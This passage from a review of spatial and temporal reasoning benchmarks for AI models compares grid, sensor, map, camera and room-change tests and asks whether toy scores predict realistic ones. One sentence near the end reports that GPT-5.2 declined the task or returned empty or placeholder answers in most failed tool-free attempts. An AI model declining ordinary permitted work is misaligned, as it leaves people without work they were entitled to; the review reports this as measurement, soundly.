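Neither model did clearly worse than predicted at any length. Small errors on single events are enough to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's fall to 13 per cent, so the fall is not evidence that it lacks some further ability that long histories require. The prediction is too low for Claude 5 Sonnet, probably because the model's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of grid. It may also be too low because the first event is always one of the eight operations, while later events include the easier single-cell changes.

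An average over eight operations also hides large differences. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol returned 25 correct grids, and 24 of them came from two operations. One recolours a connected patch, and the other packs numbers against one side and adds equal neighbours, as in the game 2048. On sliding objects, the operation closest to the trolley, the model got none of 24 grids fully right, but half of its answers had fewer than ten wrong cells. On growing and shrinking patches, the median answer had 103 wrong cells, but the model also got none right, so a score that counts only perfect grids is the same for both operations.

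After 64 events, 134 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 192 replies were empty or invalid, and 14 of the 58 valid grids were correct. Its low score at this length therefore mostly reflects how often it failed to return a usable grid.

### What a moving grid still leaves out

SnorkelSpatial and Grid-Bench have movement, order and updating, which StepGame and RoomSpace lack. They still have much in common with the static datasets. Both benchmarks give the model the complete starting state, every event and every rule. The events are ordered but have no dates, speeds or durations, so 64 events could take a minute or a year. To include the trolley, a tester would have to convert its speed to one cell per event, and the question about 5 and 10 seconds would become a question about counting events.

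A short program can solve every item in both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues gave the models no tools, so they tested how accurately a model can simulate events in text. In practice, a model that can run code could write the simulator, and the harder part would then be turning someone's description into events and rules. Grid-Bench hardly tests that step because its events are already formal statements.

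This simplicity has advantages. The text leaves nothing open, so nobody can blame a wrong answer on ambiguous wording, a recurring problem in SpaRTUN and RoomSpace. A model that loses track of objects when the text gives every move is also unlikely to do better when the text gives only some of them. Low scores on these grids are therefore more informative about real tasks than high scores.

A benchmark can test reasoning from partial information without a realistic scene. In *Theory of Space* (2026), an agent explores rooms that a program lays out on a grid. It sees only a 90-degree view at a time, chooses where to look next, and then has to answer questions that depend on combining what it saw. The benchmark still has an exact answer key.

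Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether skill on a fully described grid carries over to uncertain observations. Their benchmark has nothing like the trolley's 6-second-old camera image, since the text describes every change. Testing that case requires observations that can be late, missing or imprecise, as in STARK, a benchmark that uses sensor readings.

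## Testing models on sensor readings, maps and recorded movement

A warehouse robot rarely gets a complete description of its surroundings. It may have distances from a few sensors, a camera image that is several seconds old, and a map. Since 2024, several research groups have tested models on inputs like these. The broadest such test is STARK, which has 26 tasks and 14,552 items. Quan, Wang and colleagues built it at the University of California, Los Angeles, and present it in *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models* (2025).

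### The three levels of STARK

On the first level, the model estimates a position, a time or a sensor reading. In four of the 16 tasks it fills gaps in readings or predicts the next ones, using air quality data from Los Angeles, Californian traffic data and simulated temperatures. In the other twelve it has readings from four sensors placed at random on a plane of 10 by 10 units, and it must work out where something is or when it happened. There are five kinds of reading:

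| Reading | What one sensor establishes | Error added by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the object is somewhere on a circle | up to 1% of the distance |
| Bearing | the object is somewhere along a line | up to 3.6 degrees |
| Range and bearing | the object is at one point | both of the above |
| Proximity | the object is, or is not, within 4 units | none |
| Event | when a sound or tremor arrived | up to 0.01 seconds or minutes |

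Half of these twelve tasks involve a moving object. At each time step, the program randomly drops some of the readings, so the model may have only one distance and must then rely on the earlier positions and the fact that objects move continuously. This is similar to the case of the trolley whose last camera image is 6 seconds old.

In the second level's three tasks, the model checks how two shapes relate (for example, whether a line crosses a polygon), how two time periods relate in Allen's interval algebra, or both at once. In one sample item, an object moves across a small polygon, and the question is whether the time it spends there equals the period from 6.96 to 9.54. By the rules in the prompt, the crossing lasts from 1.99 to 9.13, so the periods overlap but are not equal, and the answer is no. Questions like this require reasoning about both space and time, unlike most in QSTRBench.

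The seven tasks on the third level require knowledge of the world. Sample questions include whether there is a hospital within 200 metres of Santa Monica Pier, and whether someone who leaves Los Angeles International Airport at 9:12 can reach the pier by 9:26 at an average of about 48 km/h. At that speed a car covers 11.2 km in 14 minutes, so the model needs to know that the drive is longer than 11.2 km.

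### Locating an object by hand

Suppose three range sensors stand at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and they read 5, 8.06 and 6.71. Each reading places the object on a circle around its sensor:

- x² + y² = 25
- (x − 10)² + y² = 65
- x² + (y − 10)² = 45

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the squares and leaves −20x + 100 = 40, so x = 3. Subtracting the first from the third leaves −20y + 100 = 20, so y = 4. The object is at (3, 4).

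Real readings contain errors. If the second sensor reads 1 per cent too high, 8.14 instead of 8.06, x comes out at about 2.94 instead of 3. The size of the effect depends on where the sensors are. If the second sensor were at (1, 0), close to the first, a 1 per cent error in its reading would move x to 2.80, about three times as far. With more than three sensors, usually no point fits all the readings exactly, so the standard method is to find the point that fits them best.

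Quan and colleagues illustrate the problem of crowded sensors with an example in which three of the four sensors are close together. The position they give for the object, (3.96, 5.79), does not fit the readings. It is 5.1 units from the first sensor, which reads 7.8. All four readings fit a point near (1.0, 2.8). Two other sample items, unrelated to each other, have the same answer, (1.26, 0.68), which fits neither. The sample answers for an ordinary range item, a proximity item and a seismic item do fit their readings, so the wrong answers are probably copying mistakes in the paper. They are still a reason to recompute STARK's answers before using its items, which takes a few lines of code.

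### How the models of early 2025 did

A full run was too expensive, so Quan and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,315 of the items. Even this subset cost about $420 to run on OpenAI's o3. For positions, they report the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. They seem to count each coordinate separately, in which case always answering (5, 5), the middle of the plane, would score about 2.9. For yes/no questions, the scores appear to be the share of wrong answers, and guessing would get half the questions wrong.

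| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating by range | 1.79 | 1.26 | 0.036 |
| Locating by bearing | 2.99 | 0.61 | 0.126 |
| Locating by proximity | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Tracking by range | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.67 |
| Tracking by proximity | 1.98 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Relations between shapes | 11.5% wrong | 4.0% wrong | 0% wrong |
| Relations between periods | 6.2% wrong | 0% wrong | 0% wrong |
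| Both together | 11.9% wrong | 0.8% wrong | 2.4% wrong |

o3's error of 0.036 on range items is about what the noise in the readings would cause, so there was little left to improve. GPT-4o did better than a fixed guess, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 3.04, did not. On bearings, GPT-4o was no better than a fixed guess either.

o3 scores poorly on the proximity tasks for a different reason. In the sample item, three sensors detect the object and the fourth doesn't. The points that fit all four readings form a strip about 1.4 units wide and more than 4 units long, and nothing in the readings favours one end over the other. Even a model that reasons perfectly would be off by some distance. The score doesn't show how much of the error was avoidable, so o3's error of 1.8 units in proximity tracking is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Quan and colleagues write that o3 led on every task, but GPT-4.5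 and even GPT-4o located objects by proximity more accurately.

The models differed little in how well they forecast sensor readings. o3's error was 9.2 per cent and GPT-4o's was 9.8, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, had 7.0. In the sample item, three air quality sensors read 17.1, 1.2 and 9.3 during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. An hour later they read 32.8, 0.2 and 21.4, and nothing in the earlier readings suggested that two of them would rise so sharply.

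The scores also overstate how well the models answered. To limit the influence of extreme errors, Quan and colleagues drop the best and worst tenth of the results on each task. On a yes/no task, a model could get up to one answer in ten wrong and still have an error of zero. The samples are small too. Most scores on the third level are multiples of 1/15, so one answer seems to change a score by nearly seven percentage points.

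All these models are several generations old, and o3 already scored as high on range items as the noise allowed. GPT-4o's low scores therefore do not indicate what current models can do.

### Letting the models write code

Quan and colleagues also let five of the models write and run Python programs. For range items, this cut the error of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model by 98 to 99 per cent. These models could set up the calculation correctly but could not do the arithmetic reliably in text.

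Tracking often got worse. GPT-4o's error in tracking a moving sound source roughly quadrupled, as did o3-mini's error in estimating when shots were fired. In one case, o4-mini wrote a program to search for a gunman's position inside a 10 by 10 km square, but the program returned a position outside it, (−12,246, 32,902). Checking that the answer was inside the square would have caught this. Quan and colleagues suggest adding such checks and letting the model revise its program.

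The apparent benefit of code depends on how many extreme results the researchers exclude. For this comparison they dropped the top and bottom quarter, not the top and bottom tenth, and found an 84 per cent cut in GPT-4o's error in locating objects from bearings. In the table of absolute scores, the same runs have an average error of 117 units on a plane 10 units wide, against 3 without code. Both can be true if most programs worked well and a few failed badly. Anyone using such a system needs both figures, since a robot that is usually accurate but sometimes calculates that a nearby shelf is 100 metres away needs a safeguard.

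On questions about amenities near a landmark, GPT-4o made no errors when it answered directly, but 52 per cent of its answers were wrong when it wrote programs. A program with only mathematical libraries cannot look up where hospitals are.

### How realistic STARK is

STARK includes missing and imprecise readings, which the grid benchmarks lack, but most of its items about position are simulated. The moving objects follow combinations of up to three patterns, such as circles, spirals and figures of eight, stretched to fill the plane. Real people and vehicles stop, wait and follow walls or roads. The sensors never report an object that isn't there, their errors always stay within a small range, and the prompt gives the sensors' exact positions. On the third level, a program also generates the week-long histories of a person's movements, partly because real ones would raise privacy problems.

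The questions that use real places were mostly too easy. Every model except Mistral-7B had an error of zero on two of these tasks, checking whether a route passes a landmark and whether a driver can arrive on time. One sample question gives directions from Lombard Street in San Francisco to the Golden Gate Bridge and asks whether the route passes San Francisco International Airport. The airport is outside the city in the opposite direction, so the answer requires almost no reasoning about the route.

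Quan and colleagues report that reasoning models often matched or beat standard programs, particularly at tracking by bearing, but those programs also had weaknesses. In their example, the tracking program started from a bad guess and by the fifth step had drifted to (19.0, 13.4), well off the plane, when the object was at (9.2, 9.2). o4-mini ended at (8.9, 9.2). But at the third step, with three sensors reporting, o4-mini's estimate was about 6 units off and the program's about 4. A program with a better starting position would be a fairer comparison.

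A later benchmark, *STReasoner* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds delayed effects. It simulates networks of places, such as road junctions, in which a change at one place takes time to reach its neighbours. In the paper's example, one junction is congested at 9:00, and the model has to work out which other junction caused it by looking for an earlier rise upstream. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well on these tasks without special training. Because these networks are also simulated, the questions have exact answers, but the delays come from the designers' equations.

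### Recorded trips in STBench

*STBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earlier attempts to replace toy scenes. It criticised SpartQA, StepGame and SpaRTUN for using "toy environments without temporal information" and introduced 13 tasks with over 60,000 items. Much of its material is recorded, including vehicle trips in the Chinese city of Xi'an and Yelp reviews of businesses.

GPT-4o was right 92 per cent of the time when choosing which region contains a given point, but 11 per cent of the time when choosing, from five options, the order in which a path passed through several regions. ChatGPT scored 92 per cent and 3 per cent on the same tasks. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that models struggle when reasoning takes several steps.

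The researchers' 15-token limit on replies is a more likely cause of this drop than small errors on single points, because it left no room to work through the points one by one. When they gave ChatGPT two examples with the reasoning written out, its score improved considerably. Small errors would not lower the score so far. The paths have 2 to 10 points, so a model that placed each point correctly 92 per cent of the time would get the whole path right in about 62 per cent of cases. The 3 per cent is also far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so something must have steered ChatGPT towards wrong options.

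Questions built from real data can still allow shortcuts. To test whether a trip passes through a point, the program takes the correct option from the middle of a stretch of the route and makes each wrong option by moving a point on the route by about 0.01 degrees in both latitude and longitude. As the paper describes it, the shift is always positive, so every wrong option is about a kilometre north and a kilometre east of a point on the route. A model could beat random guessing by picking the most south-westerly option, without looking at the route.

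The prediction task needs a simple baseline. The model sees a vehicle's positions, recorded 30 seconds apart, and predicts the next one. Most of the open models were wrong by 140 to 230 metres. A vehicle moving at 17 to 28 km/h covers that distance in 30 seconds, so predicting that the vehicle hasn't moved might be just as accurate in city traffic.

### Following people and cars between cameras

*GTR-Bench* (Xie, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a model that can process images a map and one or more short video clips from real cameras whose views don't overlap. The model must infer what happened in places that no camera covers. Half of the 420 questions follow vehicles in a city with 31 cameras, which are almost a kilometre apart on average. The other half follow pedestrians inside a building with 16 cameras.

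In the easier tasks, the model puts clips in order or picks which camera a car passed on its way, when it arrived there or how fast it was moving. In the harder ones, it predicts which camera will see the target next, or at which camera two targets will meet, and gives a time period. A wrong camera scores zero. If the camera is right, the score is the time shared by the predicted and actual periods, divided by the total time they cover. For example, if a car is in view from second 44 to second 50 and the model predicts 46 to 54, the periods share 4 of 10 seconds, so the score is 0.4.

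The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 34.9 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 34.1. With only 420 questions, this difference is far too small to rank them. People scored 78.6. A program that matches the same car or person across cameras, without a language model, scored 45.7, but Xie and colleagues ran it on only five of the seven tasks. Gemini averaged 30.2 on those five, so it trailed the program by 15.5 points rather than the 10.8 between their overall scores.

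Separating the choice of camera from the timing shows that the two leading models fail differently. These are the results when they had to forecast the next camera outdoors:

| Model | Chose the right camera | Score including time | Average overlap when the camera was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 19% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 was much better at working out where the car would go but much worse at working out when, so it would have ranked first by a wide margin on a benchmark that didn't test timing. Each row is based on 30 questions, but the indoor results show the same pattern for timing.

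Some of the difficulty may come from the test's design. The models received at most 20 video frames per question, which is less than one per second for three clips of average length. In one sample, a car is in view of a camera for only 0.3 seconds, so a forecast that is one second late scores the same as one that names the wrong camera. People also found the forecasts hardest and scored between 51 and 75 per cent on them.

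Newer models follow moving objects better, though not all of them do. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) compares how well models find objects in a single frame with how well they follow one object through a video, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Model | Finding objects in one frame | Following one object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82 | 76 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 87 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85 | 24 |

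Qwen3.5-27B finds objects better than GPT-5.6 Sol but loses track of them far more often. A high score on still images therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle movement, and neither does a high score on static text.

### Predicting how a room will change

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict the result of a change to a room, as a household robot should before moving a book with a cup on it. Its 3,862 questions cover 182 real rooms that earlier projects had photographed and scanned in 3D. The model sees several photographs of a room and reads about a change that it never sees, such as an object moving, disappearing or circling another. It then answers a question about the result, such as where the object now is or whether something else hides it. A program applies the change to the 3D scan and computes the answer. Some questions involve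 no change, and in others the whole layout turns.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of 21 models in October 2026, with 58.0 per cent, against 87.2 for people and 25.9 for random guessing. It scored 67 per cent when nothing changed, 45 when one object moved or disappeared, and 69 when the whole room turned. Turning a room changes every direction by the same angle, which may explain why the last score is so high. One of the three tasks in which the room turns also asks for directions from an object's own viewpoint. These stay the same when the object turns with the room, so a model that ignored the change would get those questions right.

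In the other prediction questions, the change alters the relation being asked about in 2,217 cases and leaves it the same in only 277. A model that can identify the original relation could therefore rule it out whenever it appears among the options, without working out what the change does.

To find out where the models fail, Li, Su and colleagues gave six models the photographs along with the objects' 3D data as text. Accuracy rose by an average of 31 percentage points for the proprietary models and 11 for the general open models. The stronger models could evidently reason about the layout once they had it, and their main difficulty was recovering it from photographs. Text-only benchmarks such as SpaRTUN don't test that step. Models trained specifically on spatial tasks scored close to random guessing on the benchmark and got slightly worse with the extra data.

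Training on questions like those in SpaceCast-Bench raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 34.0 to 65.7 per cent on that benchmark but only from 28.8 to 34.8 per cent on SpartQA. Most of the improvement was specific to that kind of question. SpaceCast-Bench also leaves out speeds and durations, although it covers the states before and after a change, so it does not test whether a model can predict when a change will take effect.

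### Questions about real maps

MapEval (2025) has 700 multiple-choice questions about 180 cities in 54 countries. The questions cover nearby places, routes and trips, some of which depend on opening hours. One part supplies the facts as text, another has the model fetch them through map software, and a third uses images. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026), a study of how to check a model's geographic reasoning, reports that the strongest models scored more than 20 percentage points below people when MapEval appeared.

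Later results on the text part are much higher. GPT-5 reached 88 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 91 per cent with a prompt designed for geographic questions. In *Spatial-Agent* (2026), a system that calls map tools, GPT-5 scored 72 per cent on the part that requires fetching the facts. The questions and systems both differ, so the 19-point gap is not all due to the tools. But a score on questions that supply the facts probably overstates how well a model would do when it has to find them.

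GS-QA (2026) has 2,800 questions generated from 28 templates and US map data. Many of the answers are names, distances or counts, so the model can't pick them from a list. Given the relevant map data for a sample of 285 questions, GPT-4o answered 66 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent on MapEval's text questions.

Questions based on real coordinates can still be ambiguous. One MapEval question asks in which direction the Little Mermaid statue lies from Copenhagen Central Station, with only north, south, east and west as options. The statue is 0.0201 degrees further north and 0.0344 degrees further east, so the larger difference in degrees is to the east. At Copenhagen's latitude, a degree of longitude is a little more than half as long as a degree of latitude. In kilometres, the statue is 2.24 to the north and 2.16 to the east, a bearing of 44 degrees, which is just inside the northern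 quarter of the compass. Wang's program computes the answer under both readings and reports that "north" is correct under only one of them. The toy datasets avoid this problem by defining what each direction means.

Current models can also read a map well but misjudge distances on it. In *MapReason-OSM* (2026), seven models recognised the symbols on street maps almost perfectly, and most planned routes that obeyed the traffic rules. When they had to choose where to place a pin, all seven did no better than chance, because the choice depended on distance along the roads rather than how close two places look in the picture. Some also gave different answers when the same map appeared at a different zoom level.

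## Whether scores on toy scenes predict scores on realistic tasks

Benchmarks built on sensors, cameras and maps resemble real tasks more than StepGame does, but a test can predict performance on a task it does not resemble. An eye chart, for example, looks nothing like a road, yet it helps an examiner judge who can see well enough to drive.

Researchers can check whether toy scores predict realistic ones by giving the same models both kinds of test, or by training models on toy scenes and seeing whether they improve on realistic tasks. For text, almost no studies compare the scores directly, and no published study appears to report a correlation across models between scores on bAbI, StepGame, SpartQA or SpaRTUN and scores on a realistic task.

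### Generated rooms and real rooms

SpatialText comes closest to testing this because it has both a realistic part and a generated one. For the realistic part, Jiang and colleagues had people describe photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms, then asked 485 questions about the descriptions. The questions range in difficulty from recalling a stated fact to planning a path or imagining that something has moved. For the generated part, a program placed objects in blocks and produced 1,592 questions. Half of the generated scenes leave out some relations, so some questions can't be answered from the text.

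Seven small models took both halves:

| Model | Generated scenes | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 69% |
| OpenPangu-Embedded-7B | 71% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues do not report a correlation, but the one calculated from their scores is 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no such trend. With only seven models, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.99. The comparison also leaves out strong models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger and scored 81 per cent on the real rooms but has no score on the generated scenes. There are no human scores for either half.

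Jiang and colleagues call changes of viewpoint the models' main weakness and write that mid-level models score below 40 per cent on them. But in their table, four of the seven small models score between 55 and 66 per cent on these questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on them (86 per cent) than on plain questions about position (75 per cent). They also describe a more specific error about a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The person's left side is to the east, but models often answered west, which would be right for someone standing and facing north.

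### Agreement that may come from general ability

Studies of image tasks have compared toy and realistic tests on more models. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,000 puzzles from computer-generated games and 400 questions about real scenes, some based on videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. It matched the two sets by the reasoning they require, not by appearance. Models' overall scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935.

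General ability could produce this figure by itself, because a strong model does better at almost everything. The separate scores for each ability allow a check. If the spatial games measure spatial reasoning in particular, they should predict the real spatial questions better than the real planning questions. The published scores give these correlations:

| | Real spatial questions | Real planning questions |
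|---|---|---|
| Spatial games | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Planning games | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Scores on the spatial games predict planning as well as they predict spatial reasoning, and scores on the planning games predict both better. General ability would explain this pattern better than a specific link between spatial games and real spatial tasks.

The agreement also disappears among the six models that scored above 40 per cent on the spatial games, where the correlation with real spatial scores is only 0.08. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on the spatial games with 70 per cent but scored 49 per cent on the real questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 25 per cent on the games and 52 per cent on the real questions. Each real score rests on about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, the game scores would not have helped anyone choose between the leading models.

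Two other comparisons found similar agreement. The scores of 17 open models on *SYNCR* (2026), a benchmark of generated videos, had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with their scores on two real-video tasks. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.87 after controlling for model size, but the paper warns that general skill with video could explain the result. *LEGO-Puzzles* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with a test on natural images, based on proprietary models and two kinds of question.

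*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, shows how to remove the effect of general ability when comparing scores on two benchmarks. It converts the scores to ranks, subtracts the part predicted by model size, model family and results on unrelated tests, and correlates what remains. Another check is to include a test whose scores should not correlate strongly with the others. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), scores from small simulated worlds had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a programming benchmark but only 0.26 with a mathematics competition. Either method would work for comparing StepGame with a set of realistic descriptions, given enough models.

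### Good rankings with poor results

A correlation shows whether two tests rank models in a similar order, but a model can come first on both and still do too badly on one to be usable. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SPACE, a set of 15 tasks from cognitive science. SPACE includes small puzzles, such as recognising a rotated shape, and larger navigation tasks. Most tasks come in two forms, one with pictures and one with grids of characters. In the text version of the larger tasks, the model reads a series of small maps along a route and then answers questions about the whole place.

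Across the ten models that took the text versions, average scores on the puzzles and on the larger tasks have a correlation of 0.97. GPT-4o nevertheless averaged 65 per cent on the puzzles and 33 per cent on the larger tasks, where chance is 15. These are some of the results in text:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding target characters in a grid | 99% | 97% | 96% | 25% |
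| Adding two grids by a rule | 94% | 92% | 98% | 25% |
| Imagining the view from another object | 56% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Choosing the correct map after a route | 47% | 52% | 67% | 25% |
| Giving the direction to a landmark after a route | 29% | 29% | 67% | 25% |

Both models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between tasks still matters. The same model that scored almost perfectly on a grid of characters did no better than guessing when it had to combine several views into one layout, so the first score did not predict the second. The form of the input also mattered. When the question about another object's view came as a picture, GPT-4o scored 27 per cent and Claude 22 per cent.

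SiT-Bench also tests whether models can combine separate views into one layout, but it uses descriptions of more realistic scenes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, 2026) turned images of streets, homes, games and robot arms into text and assembled 3,892 questions of 17 types. Models wrote the descriptions and screened the questions, and experts reviewed them. The descriptions often include exact distances and angles, so they resemble the output of a robot's vision system more than ordinary speech.

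People scored 74 per cent and random guessing scored 27. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59, and GPT-4o scored 46. Gemini slightly beat people at reasoning from another viewpoint (73 per cent against 71), but it scored 8 per cent at turning scattered observations into a map, where people scored 27. Guo and colleagues do not compare these scores with results on toy datasets.

The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* of Vira and Harris (2026) has artificial scenes but requires the model to build or plan something. Its 285 problems are in three groups. The first asks for exact facts about shapes, the second for constructions such as a dome of Lego bricks, and the third for plans, such as reshaping land so that rain collects in given pools. A program or simulator checks each answer. Vira and Harris give no human scores.

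| Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about shapes (75) | 49% | 81% | 75% |
| Constructions (171) | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Plans (39) | 28% | 39% | 50% |
| All | 35% | 58% | 58% |

GPT-5.2 had scored 92 per cent on QSTRBench's formal questions about relations but scored 58 per cent here, which shows how much harder it is to satisfy many relations at once than to combine two. In most of the failed answers from Claude and Gemini, each part was plausible but the whole broke one of the conditions. Running code helped most with the constructions, raising GPT-5.2's score by 15 points, because a program can check every condition.

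### Training on generated scenes

Evidence from training is older and more plentiful. Mirzaee and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on SpartQA's generated questions and then on 616 questions written by people. It scored 47 per cent on the human-written test, compared with 30 per cent when trained only on the human-written questions. Always giving the most common answer would score 37 per cent, and people scored 92 per cent. Training on the generated questions barely improved accuracy on yes/no questions.

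The generated questions also helped BERT on two other datasets. It needed about 1,000 training examples instead of 2,000 to reach 99 per cent on bAbI, and its accuracy on boolQ rose from 71.9 to 74.2 per cent. But boolQ consists of yes/no questions about ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with space. Mirzaee and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to reason in several steps, in which case the gain on boolQ is not evidence of better spatial reasoning.

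ReSQ, with its descriptions of real pictures, is a more direct test. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi trained BERT on different generated datasets before training it on ReSQ:

| Extra training data | Accuracy on ReSQ |
|---|---|
| none | 57.4% |
| SpartQA | 55.1% |
| simplified SpaRTUN, with fewer expressions | 58.0% |
| StepGame | 60.1% |
| SpaRTUN | 63.6% |

Training on SpaRTUN gave BERT about 38 more correct answers out of 610. This gain of 6.2 points is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 5.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The gain from StepGame was under three points and could easily be chance. The simplified version of SpaRTUN helped much less than the full one, so a good part of the benefit probably came from training on more ways to express a relation. Even with SpaRTUN, BERT closed less than a fifth of the gap to people, who scored 90 per cent.

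In later tests of larger models, the ranking on toy text was the reverse of the ranking on realistic text. In *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, given only a few examples, did better than smaller models trained for the task on ReSQ, which uses descriptions of real pictures, but worse on StepGame at every number of steps. Toy scores are therefore hard to compare between models that have trained on a dataset's templates and models that haven't.

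Most recent studies of synthetic training use images, and several report gains outside the training data. In *SpatialBlock* (2026), training on 15,000 generated block-stacking puzzles was enough for models to beat specialised spatial models on tests with real scenes. In *MultihopSpatial* (2026), training on questions that need several steps raised a small model's scores on five other spatial benchmarks and improved its control of robots in simulation.

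Other results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that 6,900 hand-picked questions raised a model's score by 7.8 points, while 200,000 template questions raised it by 1.3. The hand-picked questions came from the same project as the test, which gave them an advantage. *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (2025) also attributes the limits of template data to low variety. Moving from generated to human wording is particularly difficult. In *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025), models that did well on synthetic building instructions did poorly on instructions written by people.

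The teams that report transfer usually made the training data themselves. Guo and colleagues tested other teams' spatial models on SiT-Bench, and these models did no better than general models of similar size, and often did worse. Space-Qwen-3B scored 27 per cent, the same as guessing, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 36. Guo and colleagues highlight a less convincing comparison, between the spatial model Cosmos-Reason2-8B at 42.1 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B at 45.7. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 45.7 only when it reasoned at length before answering, and it scored 42.1 when it did not.

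### The case for toy tests

Toy tests are still useful because they avoid some faults of realistic tests. When a program generates the scene, testers can check every answer and fix errors like those in StepGame. A real description may be ambiguous, so careful readers may disagree about the right answer.

A program can also generate unlimited new toy items, and Vira and Harris published generators for some of their tasks partly to guard against memorised answers. Realistic items are harder to collect in large numbers, so scores on them are usually less precise.

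Toy tests can also separate strong models better. On the games that require satisfying several conditions at once, GPT-5.6 Sol led the best open model by 39 points, compared with 16 on the matching real questions. The games therefore need fewer items to detect a difference between two models.

The most important advantage of toy scenes is that a tester can change one feature, such as the order of the sentences in DecompSR, and keep everything else the same. If the score falls, the tester knows the cause. Harder items based on photographs or human descriptions usually have more objects, longer sentences and less familiar words all at once.

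Defenders of toy benchmarks also argue that failure on a simple task is informative, as Weston and colleagues did for bAbI. The argument requires that the model failed because it lacked reasoning the real task also needs, but it doesn't require the toy scene to look realistic.

### What perfect scores and failures establish

When a model scores near 100 per cent on fresh items with sound labels and no shortcuts, it can do the task in that form. This helps explain a later failure on a realistic task, which must have some other cause, such as unfamiliar wording, missing information or a longer problem. The score doesn't show how well the model will handle those differences. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 99 per cent on SnorkelSpatial, but we can't infer from this how well it would track objects from sensor readings like those in STARK.

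A model that scores high on a toy benchmark can do worse after a small change to the test. After training on SpartQA's generated questions, the model XLNet correctly answered 98 per cent of the benchmark's questions about which box holds an object. The score fell to 85 per cent when Mirzaee and colleagues changed some of the words for shapes, colours, sizes and relations. On the human-written version, after further training on human-written questions, it was 73 per cent. For questions about the relation between two objects, the scores on the same three tests were 95, 92 and 57 per cent. A test also can't rank models that all score perfectly, so it can't predict which of them will do better on other tasks.

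A low score is evidence of weak spatial reasoning only after the tester has ruled out other causes. On SpatialText, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1 of 200 questions about the relation between two objects in a fully described generated scene. Yet it correctly answered 42 per cent of the position questions about real rooms, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The generated questions may have required a stricter form of answer. GPT-5.2's failures on the *Spatial Competence Benchmark* are also hard to interpret. Another version of GPT-5.2 classified them and found that, in 68 per cent of the failed attempts without tools, the model had declined the task or returned an empty or placeholder answer.

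Even when a failure on a toy scene reflects a missing ability, it predicts trouble only on tasks that need that ability. A model that loses track after ten relations may be adequate for ReSQ, whose questions need at most two, but the failure would be a serious concern for a robot that has to combine dozens of observations.

### Looking inside the models

Scores alone don't show whether a model reached a correct answer through a stable representation of the scene or through patterns in the wording. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such representations in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models had to combine relations between objects, track a heading through a series of turns, and work out a position after a series of moves. They had to choose each answer without writing out their reasoning.

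The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict a fact about the scene from the model's internal activity. R² measures how much of the variation in that fact the probe predicts, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for nothing useful. These are the English results for the versions of the models trained to follow instructions, using the layer where the probe worked best:

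| Task | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, R² | Llama, accuracy | Llama, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Heading after turns | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Position after moves | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The probe recovered about as much information from Llama as from Qwen, although Llama scored only 2 to 4 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing would have scored much higher, so Llama probably failed to give its answers in the required form. These low scores are poor evidence that the model had no information about the scene.

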